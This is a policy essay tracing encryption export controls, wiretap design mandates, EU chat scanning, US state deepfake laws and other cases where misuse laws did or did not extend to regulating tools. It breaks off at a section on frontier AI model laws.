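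A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible key. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did this on a single $83,000 graphics computer, testing about 830,000 keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at that speed |
|---|---|---|
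| 40 bits | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 2^56, about 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 2^128, about 340 followed by 36 zeros | 1.3 × 10^25 years |

The student found a 40-bit key in eight days because a search succeeds, on average, about halfway through. A million such computers could try every 56-bit key in about a day, but trying every 128-bit key would take them nearly a billion times the age of the universe. A determined amateur could therefore break a 40-bit product, and a rich organization could break a 56-bit one, but nobody could break a 128-bit product by guessing keys. The National Research Council found no analysis behind the 40-bit figure and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise.

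The controls also affected Americans, who could legally use encryption of any strength within the United States. Companies often sold the same weaker version of a product everywhere. Identity checks were supposed to be exempt from the munitions rules, but most sites that offered Kerberos, a program for checking the identity of computer users, removed all its encryption code to be safe.

### A spare key for the state

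In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would give Americans strong encryption that the police could still unlock. The chip would go into telephones and other devices. Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government split into two parts and deposited with two federal agencies, an arrangement called key escrow. At the start of a call, two Clipper phones agreed on a temporary key for the conversation, and each chip transmitted a copy of that key, encrypted with its permanent one. Police with a court order could record the call, collect both parts of the permanent key from the agencies, and use them to recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

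Clipper was voluntary for the public, and few people wanted it. The encryption method was secret, so outside experts could not check it properly, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose calls the US government could decrypt. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could get the strong encryption without the escrow by sending a bogus copy of the temporary key that the other chip would accept.

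The administration then used export licensing, a level 5 control, to seek a built-in means of access, a level 4 safeguard that Congress had not required at home. In 1995 it offered easier treatment for software with keys of up to 64 bits if the makers deposited spare keys, an arrangement known as key escrow. In July 1996, Vice President Al Gore said that looser export rules depended on the industry's acceptance of key escrow, according to American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption*. In 1997 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have required a built-in means of access in encryption products sold in the United States, but it never became law.

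Meanwhile, federal prosecutors were investigating Phil Zimmermann, who in 1991 had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It had spread over the internet to other countries, which could count as exporting a munition without a license. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 after about three years, without charging him. By then people all over the world were using PGP.

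In 1994, officials decided that a cryptography textbook containing complete programs could be exported without a license, but a disk with the same programs could not. MIT Press then published the source code of PGP, the human-readable text of the program, as a book. Readers abroad could scan the book and turn it back into software.

### The 1996 compromise

The National Research Council published its study in May 1996. Thirteen of the 16 committee members had security clearances, and all 13 agreed that the public could debate the policy sensibly without seeing classified material. The committee recognized that encryption would sometimes protect terrorists and organized criminals, but concluded that wider use would do more good than harm, partly because encryption also prevents crimes such as the theft of trade secrets and credit card numbers.

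*NRC Cryptography Report* (1996) recommended that the government progressively relax export controls but keep some of them, and that products with 56-bit keys be "easily exportable". It also advised against promoting key escrow aggressively before anyone had much experience of it. Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996) reported that the committee also proposed laws to penalize the criminal use of encryption. The committee was suggesting a move down the scale, from licensing a general tool toward punishing people who misused it. Congress did not pass such a law, but in 1999 Virginia made using encryption to further a crime a separate offense.

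In December 1996, President Clinton transferred control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The move helped exporters less than they might have hoped, because Commerce wrote special rules for encryption. Other software was exempt from licensing if it was already public or available from foreign suppliers, but encryption software was not. Posting it on a website that foreigners could reach still counted as an export. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years, but only if they committed to developing products with a means of recovering keys.

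That compromise aged quickly. In 1998 EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

### Is source code speech?

In 1992, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption method he had developed, called Snuffle. The department told him he needed a license for his academic paper, the source code and instructions that restated the code in English. It dropped its claim over the paper after he sued.

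In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999), a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein on May 6, 1999, by two votes to one. The judges divided over whether source code is expression, with Nelson dissenting. Betty Fletcher wrote for the majority that programmers write source code to be read and use it to explain ideas to one another. Requiring a license before publication was therefore a prior restraint, a form of censorship that the First Amendment almost never permits. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought publication inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard that Fletcher thought barely limited their discretion. They also faced no firm deadline once an application reached the president, and no court could review their decision.

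The ruling covered only source code, so the government could still require licenses for finished programs and hardware. It also lasted only a few months. The appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*), and the government changed its rules before that panel could decide.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs needed export licenses, but that he could freely export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code. A trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that what code does matters more than what it expresses. Martin (2000), writing for another appeals court in *Junger v. Daley*, reversed that decision. He held that source code is protected speech because it communicates ideas to programmers,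 just as a musical score communicates to musicians even though few other people can read it. He added that national security could outweigh this protection, and sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider under the new export rules.

Bernstein and Junger established less than people often suppose. The Bernstein opinion has no force as precedent, and Junger held that the First Amendment covers source code but left open how far the government may regulate it. The appeals court that upheld New Jersey's law on gun files in 2026 was therefore free to treat purely functional code differently.

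### The controls come off

At the end of 1998, the Commerce Department allowed the export of encryption with keys of any length to insurers, health organizations, online merchants and foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Banks already had similar privileges. On September 16, 1999, the White House announced that it would allow these exports to nearly everyone, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the change into effect on January 14, 2000.

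Under the new rule, a company could export encryption of any strength to any private customer after a single technical review, except in embargoed or sanctioned places. The company could start shipping if officials did not object within 30 days of a complete application. Widely sold "retail" products could also go to foreign governments. For most open-source software, programmers only had to email the government a copy of the code or its web address. In October, the Bureau of Export Administration removed the 30-day wait and the separate rules for government buyers for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

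### Why the government gave way

The order in which customers got relief from the controls suggests that commerce drove the change. Banks came first because officials thought the financial system was worth protecting with strong encryption. The same reasoning then applied to online shops and soon to anyone who accepted a credit card number. By 1999 secure payments were too common for the government to handle by exception.

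Foreign competition is a more complicated explanation. By March 1996, one survey had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including many made outside the United States. But a government study that year found no foreign general-purpose programs, such as word processors, with encryption built in. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad because American companies dominated the software market. Those companies feared losing that position, and their fear influenced policy even though foreign rivals had not yet supplied the products that the controls held back. The January 2000 rule mentions companies' worry that the EU would free its own trade in encryption and promises that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage, a promise kept in the October rule.

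Court losses probably influenced the treatment of open-source code more than the policy as a whole. The White House announcement came four months after Fletcher's ruling, which still stood. As FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* noted, the ruling had thrown the export regime into uncertainty. But the government gave up much more than Bernstein had won. No court had told it to stop licensing finished products, which were what most companies wanted to sell.

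Free software made the controls less useful even to people who supported them. A government can license a company that sells packaged software, but it cannot recall a program once thousands of people have copied it. Slashdot's *Open Source's Role in Lowering Export Restrictions* quotes Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and the computer scientist Susan Landau arguing that open-source software had made software in general harder to control. The argument is strong for PGP but weaker for the products most people used, which the controls had held back for years while PGP was available free.

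Commercial demand therefore seems the most important cause, with free software reducing what the government stood to lose by lifting the controls. An industry with money and customers wanted the controls gone, and civil liberties groups and academics supported it. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reported that the industry saw the outcome as a victory. The policy stayed in place after the terrorist attacks of 2001. Some politicians called for built-in government access, but Congress did not require it (Diffie and Landau, *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*).

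The government kept some of what it had wanted from licensing. The technical review preserved its early look at new products, one of the two purposes of licensing that the National Research Council had identified. Encryption is still on the Commerce Department's control list. Exporters must classify their products, submit some of them for review and file certain reports, and they may need licenses for some government customers and for embargoed countries. For an ordinary app with standard encryption, this is mostly paperwork. Since 2021, developers of open-source software that uses standard methods have not had to send the email.

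### Wiretaps by design

While officials were losing the fight over exports, Congress passed a narrower law to help the police carry out wiretaps. American law had allowed wiretaps with a court order since 1968, but digital telephone networks were making them technically difficult. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994, a level 4 rule, required telephone companies to design their networks so that they could isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to the police.

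CALEA does not require a telephone company to decrypt a customer's messages, or to make sure that the government can, unless the company provided the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. A company can therefore legally encrypt calls without keeping the keys. The act also excluded "information services", which at the time meant email and most of the internet.

In 2005, the FCC extended the duty to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with ordinary phone numbers. It relied on a clause in CALEA covering services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service. An appeals court upheld the extension in 2006 by two votes to one. The same court had struck down the FCC's broadcast flag a year earlier, when the commission had no such clause. A clause in a narrow statute thus let the FCC extend a design rule from telephones to the internet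 without new legislation.

The exception for encryption has lasted 32 years, however, and messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp remain outside the act. When the FBI wanted to open a dead gunman's iPhone in 2016, it used a general law from 1789 to persuade a judge to order Apple to write software that would weaken the phone's passcode protection. Apple refused. The FBI then paid someone else to open the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the 1789 law allowed such an order.

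### Apple's British customers

Britain took a more direct approach. Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister give a company a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The notice may require the company to be able to remove encryption it applied itself. A judicial commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance powers, must approve the notice first. Investigators still need separate authority to obtain a particular person's data. In 2024 Parliament added a power to make companies tell the government in advance about product changes that could reduce its access.

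The dispute with Apple concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts most of a customer's iCloud data with keys kept only on the customer's devices. Apple cannot read that data even when it receives a lawful request. Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025 after receiving a notice. New British backups would therefore use keys that Apple holds.

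American officials objected because the order reportedly reached customers outside Britain. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. Two months later, the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) says the new order covered only British users. Apple's first legal claim had ended because circumstances had changed, and the company brought a second in July 2026.

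For nearly two years, ministers refused to confirm that any notice existed. On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that confirming it would not damage national security, and stated that Apple had received one (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The tribunal will also hear a challenge from claimants including the civil liberties organizations Privacy International and Liberty.

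Under Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018, agencies can ask a company for help, order it to use an ability it already has, or order it to build a new one. Both kinds of order must relate to national security or to crimes punishable by at least three years in prison. Neither can require a company to create a "systemic weakness", including a new ability to decrypt that would put other customers at risk. Critics complained that this limit was vague, but Britain's act has no equivalent. If Australia gave Apple an order like the one it reportedly received from Britain in early 2025, this clause would probably be Apple's best defense.

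### Scanning in the European Union

The EU has been arguing about private messages since 2022. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies voluntarily search messages for child sexual abuse material. They usually reduce each picture to a digital fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. This works only if the company can see the picture. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company sees only scrambled data.

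European privacy law would normally forbid such searches, but the EU has allowed them since 2021 under temporary exceptions. These exceptions allow the searches but don't require them, so they don't fit any of the five levels. The arrangement nearly ended for good in March 2026 after votes in the European Parliament, one of them decided by a single vote, according to a campaigner quoted in Tsai's blog post *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (2025, later updated). The EU adopted a new exception in July, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). It runs until April 3, 2028 and expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted messages.

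The European Commission's 2022 proposal for a permanent law went much further. It would have let authorities issue detection orders requiring a service to search for known images, new images and grooming, meaning an adult's attempts to win a child's trust in order to abuse the child. The orders could have covered encrypted services. A company cannot search messages it cannot read, so it would have had to drop the encryption or check messages on the customer's phone before encrypting them, which is called client-side scanning. A detection order covering an encrypted service belongs at level 4.

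Both of the EU's lawmaking bodies have since retreated from that proposal, but in different ways. In 2023 the Parliament voted for compulsory scanning orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judge's approval, and it wanted to protect end-to-end encryption. In November 2025 the Council, which represents national governments, dropped compulsory scanning and asked for a permanent right to scan voluntarily. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes their disagreement as whether services may scan everyone or must scan suspects.

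The negotiators provisionally agreed in 2026 to leave out encrypted messages, but that agreement may not last. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported on December 2 that Ireland, which chairs the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could open the way to client-side scanning. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for all three kinds of abuse, according to a leaked German cable summarized in *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026). The next negotiating session is due on December 8, and the temporary exception will remain even if that session fails.

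### What the police need and what a lock can do

Democracies have long let judges authorize the police to open a suspect's letters or listen to a suspect's calls. Law enforcement argues that encryption without a spare key defeats such warrants, because the company that designed the product, rather than a judge, then decides whether the police can have access. The National Research Council considered this concern legitimate and gave the example of two terrorists discussing a bomb. In child abuse cases the problem starts earlier, since the police may never learn that there is a suspect unless somebody finds the pictures. During the EU negotiations, a Spanish representative mentioned that a Spanish organization had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok.

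Security researchers reply that anyone who steals or misuses a key made for the police can unlock everything it protects, and that a store of millions of keys is an obvious target. Intruders have already broken into wiretap systems built for the police. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used one inside Vodafone's Greek network to listen to the prime minister's calls. In 2024, American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. A company that has built access for one government will also find it harder to refuse others.

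Client-side scanning does not require a spare key, so researchers object to it on other grounds. In 2021, a group of cryptographers concluded that it amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. The list of forbidden pictures could later include political material, and users could not easily check. The software would also make mistakes. If people send a billion pictures a day and it wrongly flags one in 10,000, someone would have to review 100,000 innocent pictures every day. Matching pictures against fingerprints of known images produces relatively few such errors, and the Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity, argues that this matching is effective and protects privacy. Software that has to judge new pictures or detect grooming in a conversation is much less certain. Nearly 600 scientists urged the EU in an open letter to abandon untargeted scanning, according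 to a campaigner's account, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026).

Criminals can switch to free software, as the researchers point out, but many use whatever came with the phone, which is why the police care so much about Apple. The stronger argument against built-in access is that it weakens security for all customers in order to reach a few. Police can often get the same evidence from a seized device, an informant or the other person in the conversation. These methods are slow and expensive, and they don't help when police have no suspect, but they mostly affect the people under investigation.

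### Did crime bring the controls back?

| Year | Law or policy | Level | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | Export licensing of encryption as a munition | 5 | Replaced by Commerce Department rules |
| 1993 | Clipper chip | None (voluntary) | Abandoned |
| 1994 | CALEA | 4 | In force; extended to broadband in 2005 |
| 2000 | Relaxed export rules | 5, for a few customers and countries | In force, with later easing |
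| 2016 | British technical capability notices | 4 | In force; Apple's challenge due for hearing in 2027 |
| 2018 | Australian Assistance and Access Act | 4 | In force |
| 2022 | EU detection orders | 4 | Under negotiation |
| 2026 | EU permission for voluntary scanning | None (voluntary) | Runs until April 2028 |

Governments can undo controls on a general technology, even controls justified by national security. The United States took 17 years to loosen its encryption controls, from the first easing in 1983 to the rule of January 2000, and has not reversed the change. But conditions were unusually favorable. The industry was rich, ordinary commerce depended on encryption, and anyone could copy the software for free. Makers of 3D printers and DNA synthesizers have far fewer customers, and their machines can't be downloaded like software.

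Since then, governments have used the investigation of crime to influence product design. CALEA and the British and Australian acts all do this openly. They are unusual examples of the enforcement-need route, because lawmakers were trying to preserve an existing investigative power as technology changed. Terrorism and child abuse had been crimes for generations without leading to rules about encryption. Such rules became attractive when strong encryption spread to ordinary phones and online storage, and it would have spread regardless of the criminal law.

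The two kinds of law can proceed separately, as they have in the EU. In June 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on an update to the criminal law on child sexual abuse, according to EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* (2026), while the scanning proposal, which addresses the same crimes, remained stalled. In Britain, Apple's customers lost Advanced Data Protection more than two years before any court is likely to decide whether the order that led Apple to withdraw it was lawful.

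## How often do misuse laws stay narrow?

The five histories are famous for their outcomes, so they can't show how often narrow laws stay narrow. Several organizations keep lists of American deepfake laws, which are better evidence because they include every state's statutes, whether or not the state later adopted broader controls.

### Forty-eight states and one outright ban

By June 2026, 48 of the 50 states had laws on sexual deepfakes made without consent, on AI-generated child sexual abuse images, or on both, according to MultiState. Only Minnesota had banned nudification tools outright, and an appeals court has since paused that ban, MPR News reported. Texas and California had passed laws aimed at the operators of nudification services. So 2 percent of the states with a narrow law had banned the tools, and 6 percent had either banned the tools or targeted their operators.

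In late July, Ryan (2026) published a new count in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, and the total was still 48. The two exceptions were Ohio and New Mexico, according to Ballotpedia (2026), an online encyclopedia of American politics.

Most of the growth has been at level 1 (harmful conduct). The number of states with laws on sexual deepfakes rose from 32 to 45 in the first half of 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*. Legislatures often just amended an older statute. WashU Law's *Explicit Images*, a table of state laws, lists such amendments in New York, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and other states. The laws also widened in scope but stayed at level 1. In January 2026, Ballotpedia counted 18 states whose laws covered both adults and child abuse images, and in July it counted 36.

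Legislatures have regulated companies less often. Of the 64 deepfake laws states adopted in the first half of 2025, 42 dealt with sexual content and only nine regulated technology companies, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025). Some duties on companies apply at level 2 (hosting and spreading) and don't affect image software. Florida and Utah, for example, require platforms to remove intimate images on request.

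These counts are weak evidence against the strong claim because the laws are new. By Ryan's count, states passed 87 percent of their deepfake laws in 2024 or later. Minnesota took three years to go from its first law to its ban, and a state that passed its first law in 2025 won't have had three years until 2028.

The counts can't test the weak claim either. That would require comparing states that have the narrow law with states that don't, and only Ohio and New Mexico don't. Neither has regulated the tools, but that would be likely even if the narrow law made no difference. If every state had a 3-in-48 chance of having regulated tool operators by now, the chance that neither of two given states had done so would be (45/48)², or 88 percent.

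Comparing early adopters with late ones is slightly more informative. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) lists nine states that passed such laws before 2024: Virginia, California, Hawaii, Georgia, Illinois, Texas, New York, Minnesota and Louisiana. All three states that have regulated nudification tools or their operators are among the nine. The weak claim predicts this pattern, but California and Texas legislate early on many kinds of technology and might have regulated operators early anyway. Virginia, which acted first, has not regulated the tools or their operators.

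Pennsylvania may be the next state to broaden its controls. In December 2024 it extended its law on intimate images to deepfakes, through a bill sponsored by Senator Tracy Pennycuick. A high school student there later used Movely, an app advertised for animating photographs, to make and share fake nudes of five girls in his class. In June 2026 Pennycuick proposed a ban on distributing nudification apps, which she said have no legitimate use, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *‘Nudification’ apps have states ‘scrambling’ to hold big tech accountable* (2026). Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, wants the bill to cover app stores too, since Apple and Google have rules against such apps but still carry them. A sponsor returning with a broader bill is one sign of political momentum, although in this case the student's classmates had also given her a new reason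 to act.

### Election deepfakes

States began passing laws on election deepfakes in 2019 too. Twenty-nine states have one in effect, and courts have permanently blocked two more, in California and Hawaii, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Ryan's figure is 33 because it includes every state that ever enacted such a law. Massachusetts, for instance, passed one in November 2024 that expired the following February.

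Nearly all these laws apply to people who make, pay for or distribute political messages. Most require a label on the deepfake, typically during the 90 days before an election, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban deceptive deepfakes even if labeled, though the Texas ban covers only the 30 days before an election. The candidate shown can usually sue whoever paid for the ad, and penalties range from small fines to prison, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's guide. Most states exempt platforms and news organizations.

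None of these laws restricts the software. Colorado comes closest by requiring an ad's metadata to name the tool that made the deepfake, but that duty falls on the advertiser. A Vermont bill on platforms failed in May 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*. Texas has kept its 2019 law at level 1 for seven years, and five more bills on election deepfakes failed there in 2025.

Laws against political deepfakes are probably easier to enforce than laws against sexual ones. Someone has to pay for a political ad, and it works only if voters see it, whereas the man who made sexual pictures of some 80 women in Minnesota apparently kept them to himself. Lawmakers also have no obvious dedicated tool to ban, because people make political deepfakes with ordinary image and voice software.

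Some of these laws have fared badly in court. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, posted a parody campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire". California's governor said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws. AB 2839 banned deceptive election content from 120 days before an election and allowed satire only with a prominent label (level 1). AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label such content (level 2). Kohls sued the day the governor signed them.

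Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 two weeks later, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". He made the order permanent in August 2025. According to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, he found that the required label would "kill the joke" and that the state could not say whether Kohls's own video broke the law. He also barred California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and the video platform Rumble under Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. California has appealed.

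In January 2026 another federal judge struck down Hawaii's law in a suit by the Babylon Bee, a satirical website. The law covered reckless distribution of deceptive media that risked harming a candidate, according to *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a post on the Volokh Conspiracy blog. X is also challenging Minnesota's election law. The state wants the case dismissed, arguing that X has not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

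A law can therefore stay close to the harmful act and still be unconstitutional, especially if the act is political speech. Axios reported that California is now relying on its AI Transparency Act, which requires disclosures on AI-generated images. This law applies to companies that supply large image generators, so it belongs at level 4 (safeguards in general tools). The governor signed it in September 2024, before Mendez had ruled on anything, so it was not a response to the state losing its rule on conduct.

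### Four fields where the law reached tools

Wiretapping law has covered equipment since 1968. A 1934 statute had forbidden intercepting calls and disclosing what was heard, without mentioning devices. The Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968 banned secret listening more generally, as well as making, selling, advertising or possessing devices "primarily useful" for it. The Senate committee's examples included a transmitter disguised as a martini olive. Ordinary microphones and tape recorders remained legal. Prosecutors have since applied the device ban to phone spyware, and in 2014 the seller of the StealthGenie app pleaded guilty and paid a $500,000 fine. After 58 years the ban still covers only dedicated tools (level 3). CALEA later imposed design duties on telephone companies, but to help the police listen rather than to prevent illegal wiretapping.

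Hacking law also expanded from acts to tools, with more trouble for general-purpose tools. Britain made unauthorized access to computers a crime in 1990. Section 3A of the same act, in force since 2008, makes it a crime to supply a program or other article believing it is likely to be used for such an offense. Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, adopted in 2007 to carry out Article 6 of the Convention on Cybercrime, covers making or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit computer crimes. Security researchers test networks with the same kinds of programs that intruders use, so some German developers took their tools offline or moved them to foreign websites. In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court dismissed complaints about the section, reasoning that it covers only programs that someone wrote or adapted for crime. The ruling largely removed the legal threat to dual-use tools,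 but it came two years after the developers had reacted.

Separately, about 40 countries agreed in 2013 to require licenses for exporting systems that run hacking programs ("intrusion software"), mainly because companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. These controls are level 5, but only for exports. When the United States published draft rules in 2015, researchers objected that they would need licenses to share evidence of security flaws with colleagues abroad. The government withdrew the draft, negotiated exemptions and adopted a narrower rule in 2021.

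Laws against counterfeiting have covered tools for much longer. The United States banned unauthorized plates for printing its paper money in the 1860s, and color copiers later made counterfeiting possible for anyone with access to an office. Copier makers and central banks responded with safeguards. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small rings that copiers detect and block from being copied, and since about 2003 Photoshop and some other programs have blocked users from opening pictures of banknotes. Companies adopted these safeguards voluntarily, so a general tool now has level 4 protection without a level 4 law. The safeguards have not stopped people from counterfeiting with home printers. According to Secret Service figures that Bloomberg reported in 2014, inkjet and laser printers produced about 60 percent of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States in 2013, compared with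 less than 1 percent in 1995. Gun parts would be harder to detect than banknotes, which central banks can design for detection.

The United States put methamphetamine under strict drug controls in 1971. In 1980 it also controlled phenylacetone, then the main ingredient, and illegal producers switched to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are used in cold and asthma medicines. A 1988 act required anyone selling these chemicals in bulk to keep records, but it exempted finished medicines, so producers bought pills. Congress extended the rules to ephedrine pills in 1993 and to pseudoephedrine pills in 1996. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 then made pharmacies keep the pills behind the counter, check each buyer's identity, record the sale and limit the amount. For a quarter of a century, producers evaded each rule and the government responded with another. This fits Volokh's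 enforcement-need route better than anything in the five histories.

### What the precursor rules achieved

The effects of these rules are unusually well documented. *The War on Drugs*, a 2009 paper by the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia in the *American Economic Review*, examines one episode. In May 1995 federal agents shut down two suppliers that, by the government's estimate, provided more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine nationwide. The paper compares prices, hospital records, arrests and drug tests before and after the shutdown, mostly in California.

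| Measure | Change after the shutdown |
|---|---|
| Price | Tripled |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 percent |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50 percent |
| Treatment admissions | Fell by 35 percent |
| Use among people arrested | Fell by 55 percent |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50 percent |

The price returned to normal within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests had nearly recovered within 18 months, as producers found other sources. Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime. In a before-and-after comparison, the effect of another change can look like the effect of the policy, but few other explanations would fit such a sudden collapse and recovery.

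They studied the pharmacy rules with Matthew Weinberg in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2014). Many states had restricted sales of the pills at different times shortly before the federal rules took effect, so the economists could compare states that had restrictions with states that did not yet have them. The restrictions cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by about 36 percent but had little detectable effect on consumption. By then large producers, many in Mexico, supplied most of the drug and did not buy their ingredients at American pharmacies. Closing small laboratories still prevented some fires, burns and contaminated homes.

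Drug companies kept many cold medicines on open shelves by replacing pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine. Nearly two decades later, in 2023, a panel of government advisers concluded unanimously that phenylephrine taken by mouth does not relieve congestion. Oregon and Mississippi had gone further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, which put them at level 5. Both dropped the requirement in 2022.

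### Fields that mostly stayed with conduct

Congress made identity theft a federal crime in 1998 and added a mandatory two-year sentence for its aggravated form in 2004. The Federal Trade Commission still received more than 1.1 million reports of identity theft in 2024. Yet people don't need a license to own a scanner, and printers don't have to check whose name is on a document. The Supreme Court even narrowed the aggravated offense in *Dubin v. United States* (2023), ruling that it applies only if misusing someone's identity is central to the crime.

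Still, identity theft law covers more than conduct. Congress had banned equipment for forging identity documents in 1982, 16 years before it named the crime of identity theft, and in 2000 it extended that ban to templates and computer files. Since 2003 it has also required shops to leave most of a card number off printed receipts, and lenders to watch for signs of fraud. The field has therefore been at level 3 from the start, with some safeguards required of businesses that hold personal data.

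Covert filming is a clearer example. A 2004 federal law made it a crime to film someone's private parts without consent on federal property, and most states have similar laws. In 2009 Representative Peter King proposed requiring phones to make a sound when they take a picture, but the bill died in committee. England and Wales made voyeurism an offense in 2003 and widened the law at level 1 in 2019 to include photographs taken under clothing. Neither the United States nor England and Wales requires ordinary cameras to prevent such pictures. The American ban on wiretapping devices concerns conversations, so it doesn't cover a hidden camera that records no sound.

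Other countries have gone further. Germany bans cameras and microphones disguised as everyday objects if they can secretly record and transmit. In 2017, its telecommunications regulator used this ban to take a talking doll, My Friend Cayla, off the market. Phones sold in Japan and South Korea make a shutter noise because of industry standards, not a statute.

American law on laser pointers has stayed narrow. In 2012 Congress made it a crime to aim one at an aircraft, which can dazzle the pilot. Pilots reported about 3,600 such incidents in 2011 and about 13,300 in 2023, and the police rarely catch anyone. Congress still has not banned or licensed laser pointers, though federal rules had limited their power long before 2012. In Australia, several people aimed lasers at planes approaching Sydney in March 2008. Within months, the national government restricted imports of the stronger pointers,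 and New South Wales classed laser pointers as prohibited weapons. Endangering an aircraft was already a crime in both countries, so the older law alone can't explain why they chose differently.

The table below lists hand-picked cases, so the share in which the law extended to tools is not an estimate of how often narrow laws expand.

| Field | Conduct rule | Rule on tools | Level in December 2026 |
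|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes, 48 US states | From 2019 | Minnesota, 2026; also Texas and California | 1 or 2 in most states; 4 in Minnesota, but paused |
| Election deepfakes, US states | From 2019 | None specific to elections | 1 |
| Wiretapping, US | 1934 | 1968 | 3 |
| Hacking, Britain | 1990 | 2008 | 3; 5 for some exports |
| Hacking, Germany | 1986 | 2007 | 3; 5 for some exports |
| Methamphetamine, US | 1971 | 1980 for phenylacetone; 1988 to 2005 for other precursors | 5 for phenylacetone; 4 for cold medicines |
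| Counterfeit paper money, US | 1860s | 1860s | 3, with voluntary safeguards in copiers and software |
| Identity theft, US | 1998 | 1982, for forging equipment | 3, with some safeguards for businesses |
| Covert filming, US | 2004 | None for silent cameras | 1 |
| Covert filming, England and Wales | 2003 | None | 1 |
| Lasers aimed at aircraft, US | 2012 | None since; older limit on power | 1, apart from the power limit |
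| Lasers aimed at aircraft, New South Wales | Before 2008 | 2008 | 5 |

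## Have broader controls on AI models grown out of misuse laws?

Laws on wiretapping, lasers and hidden cameras each deal with one kind of abuse. Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws on the most capable general AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. These laws put duties on developers before anyone has misused a model, so they belong at level 4 (safeguards required of general tools). If AI misuse laws tend to grow into controls on the technology, there should be some evidence of it in these laws.

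### Use or development?

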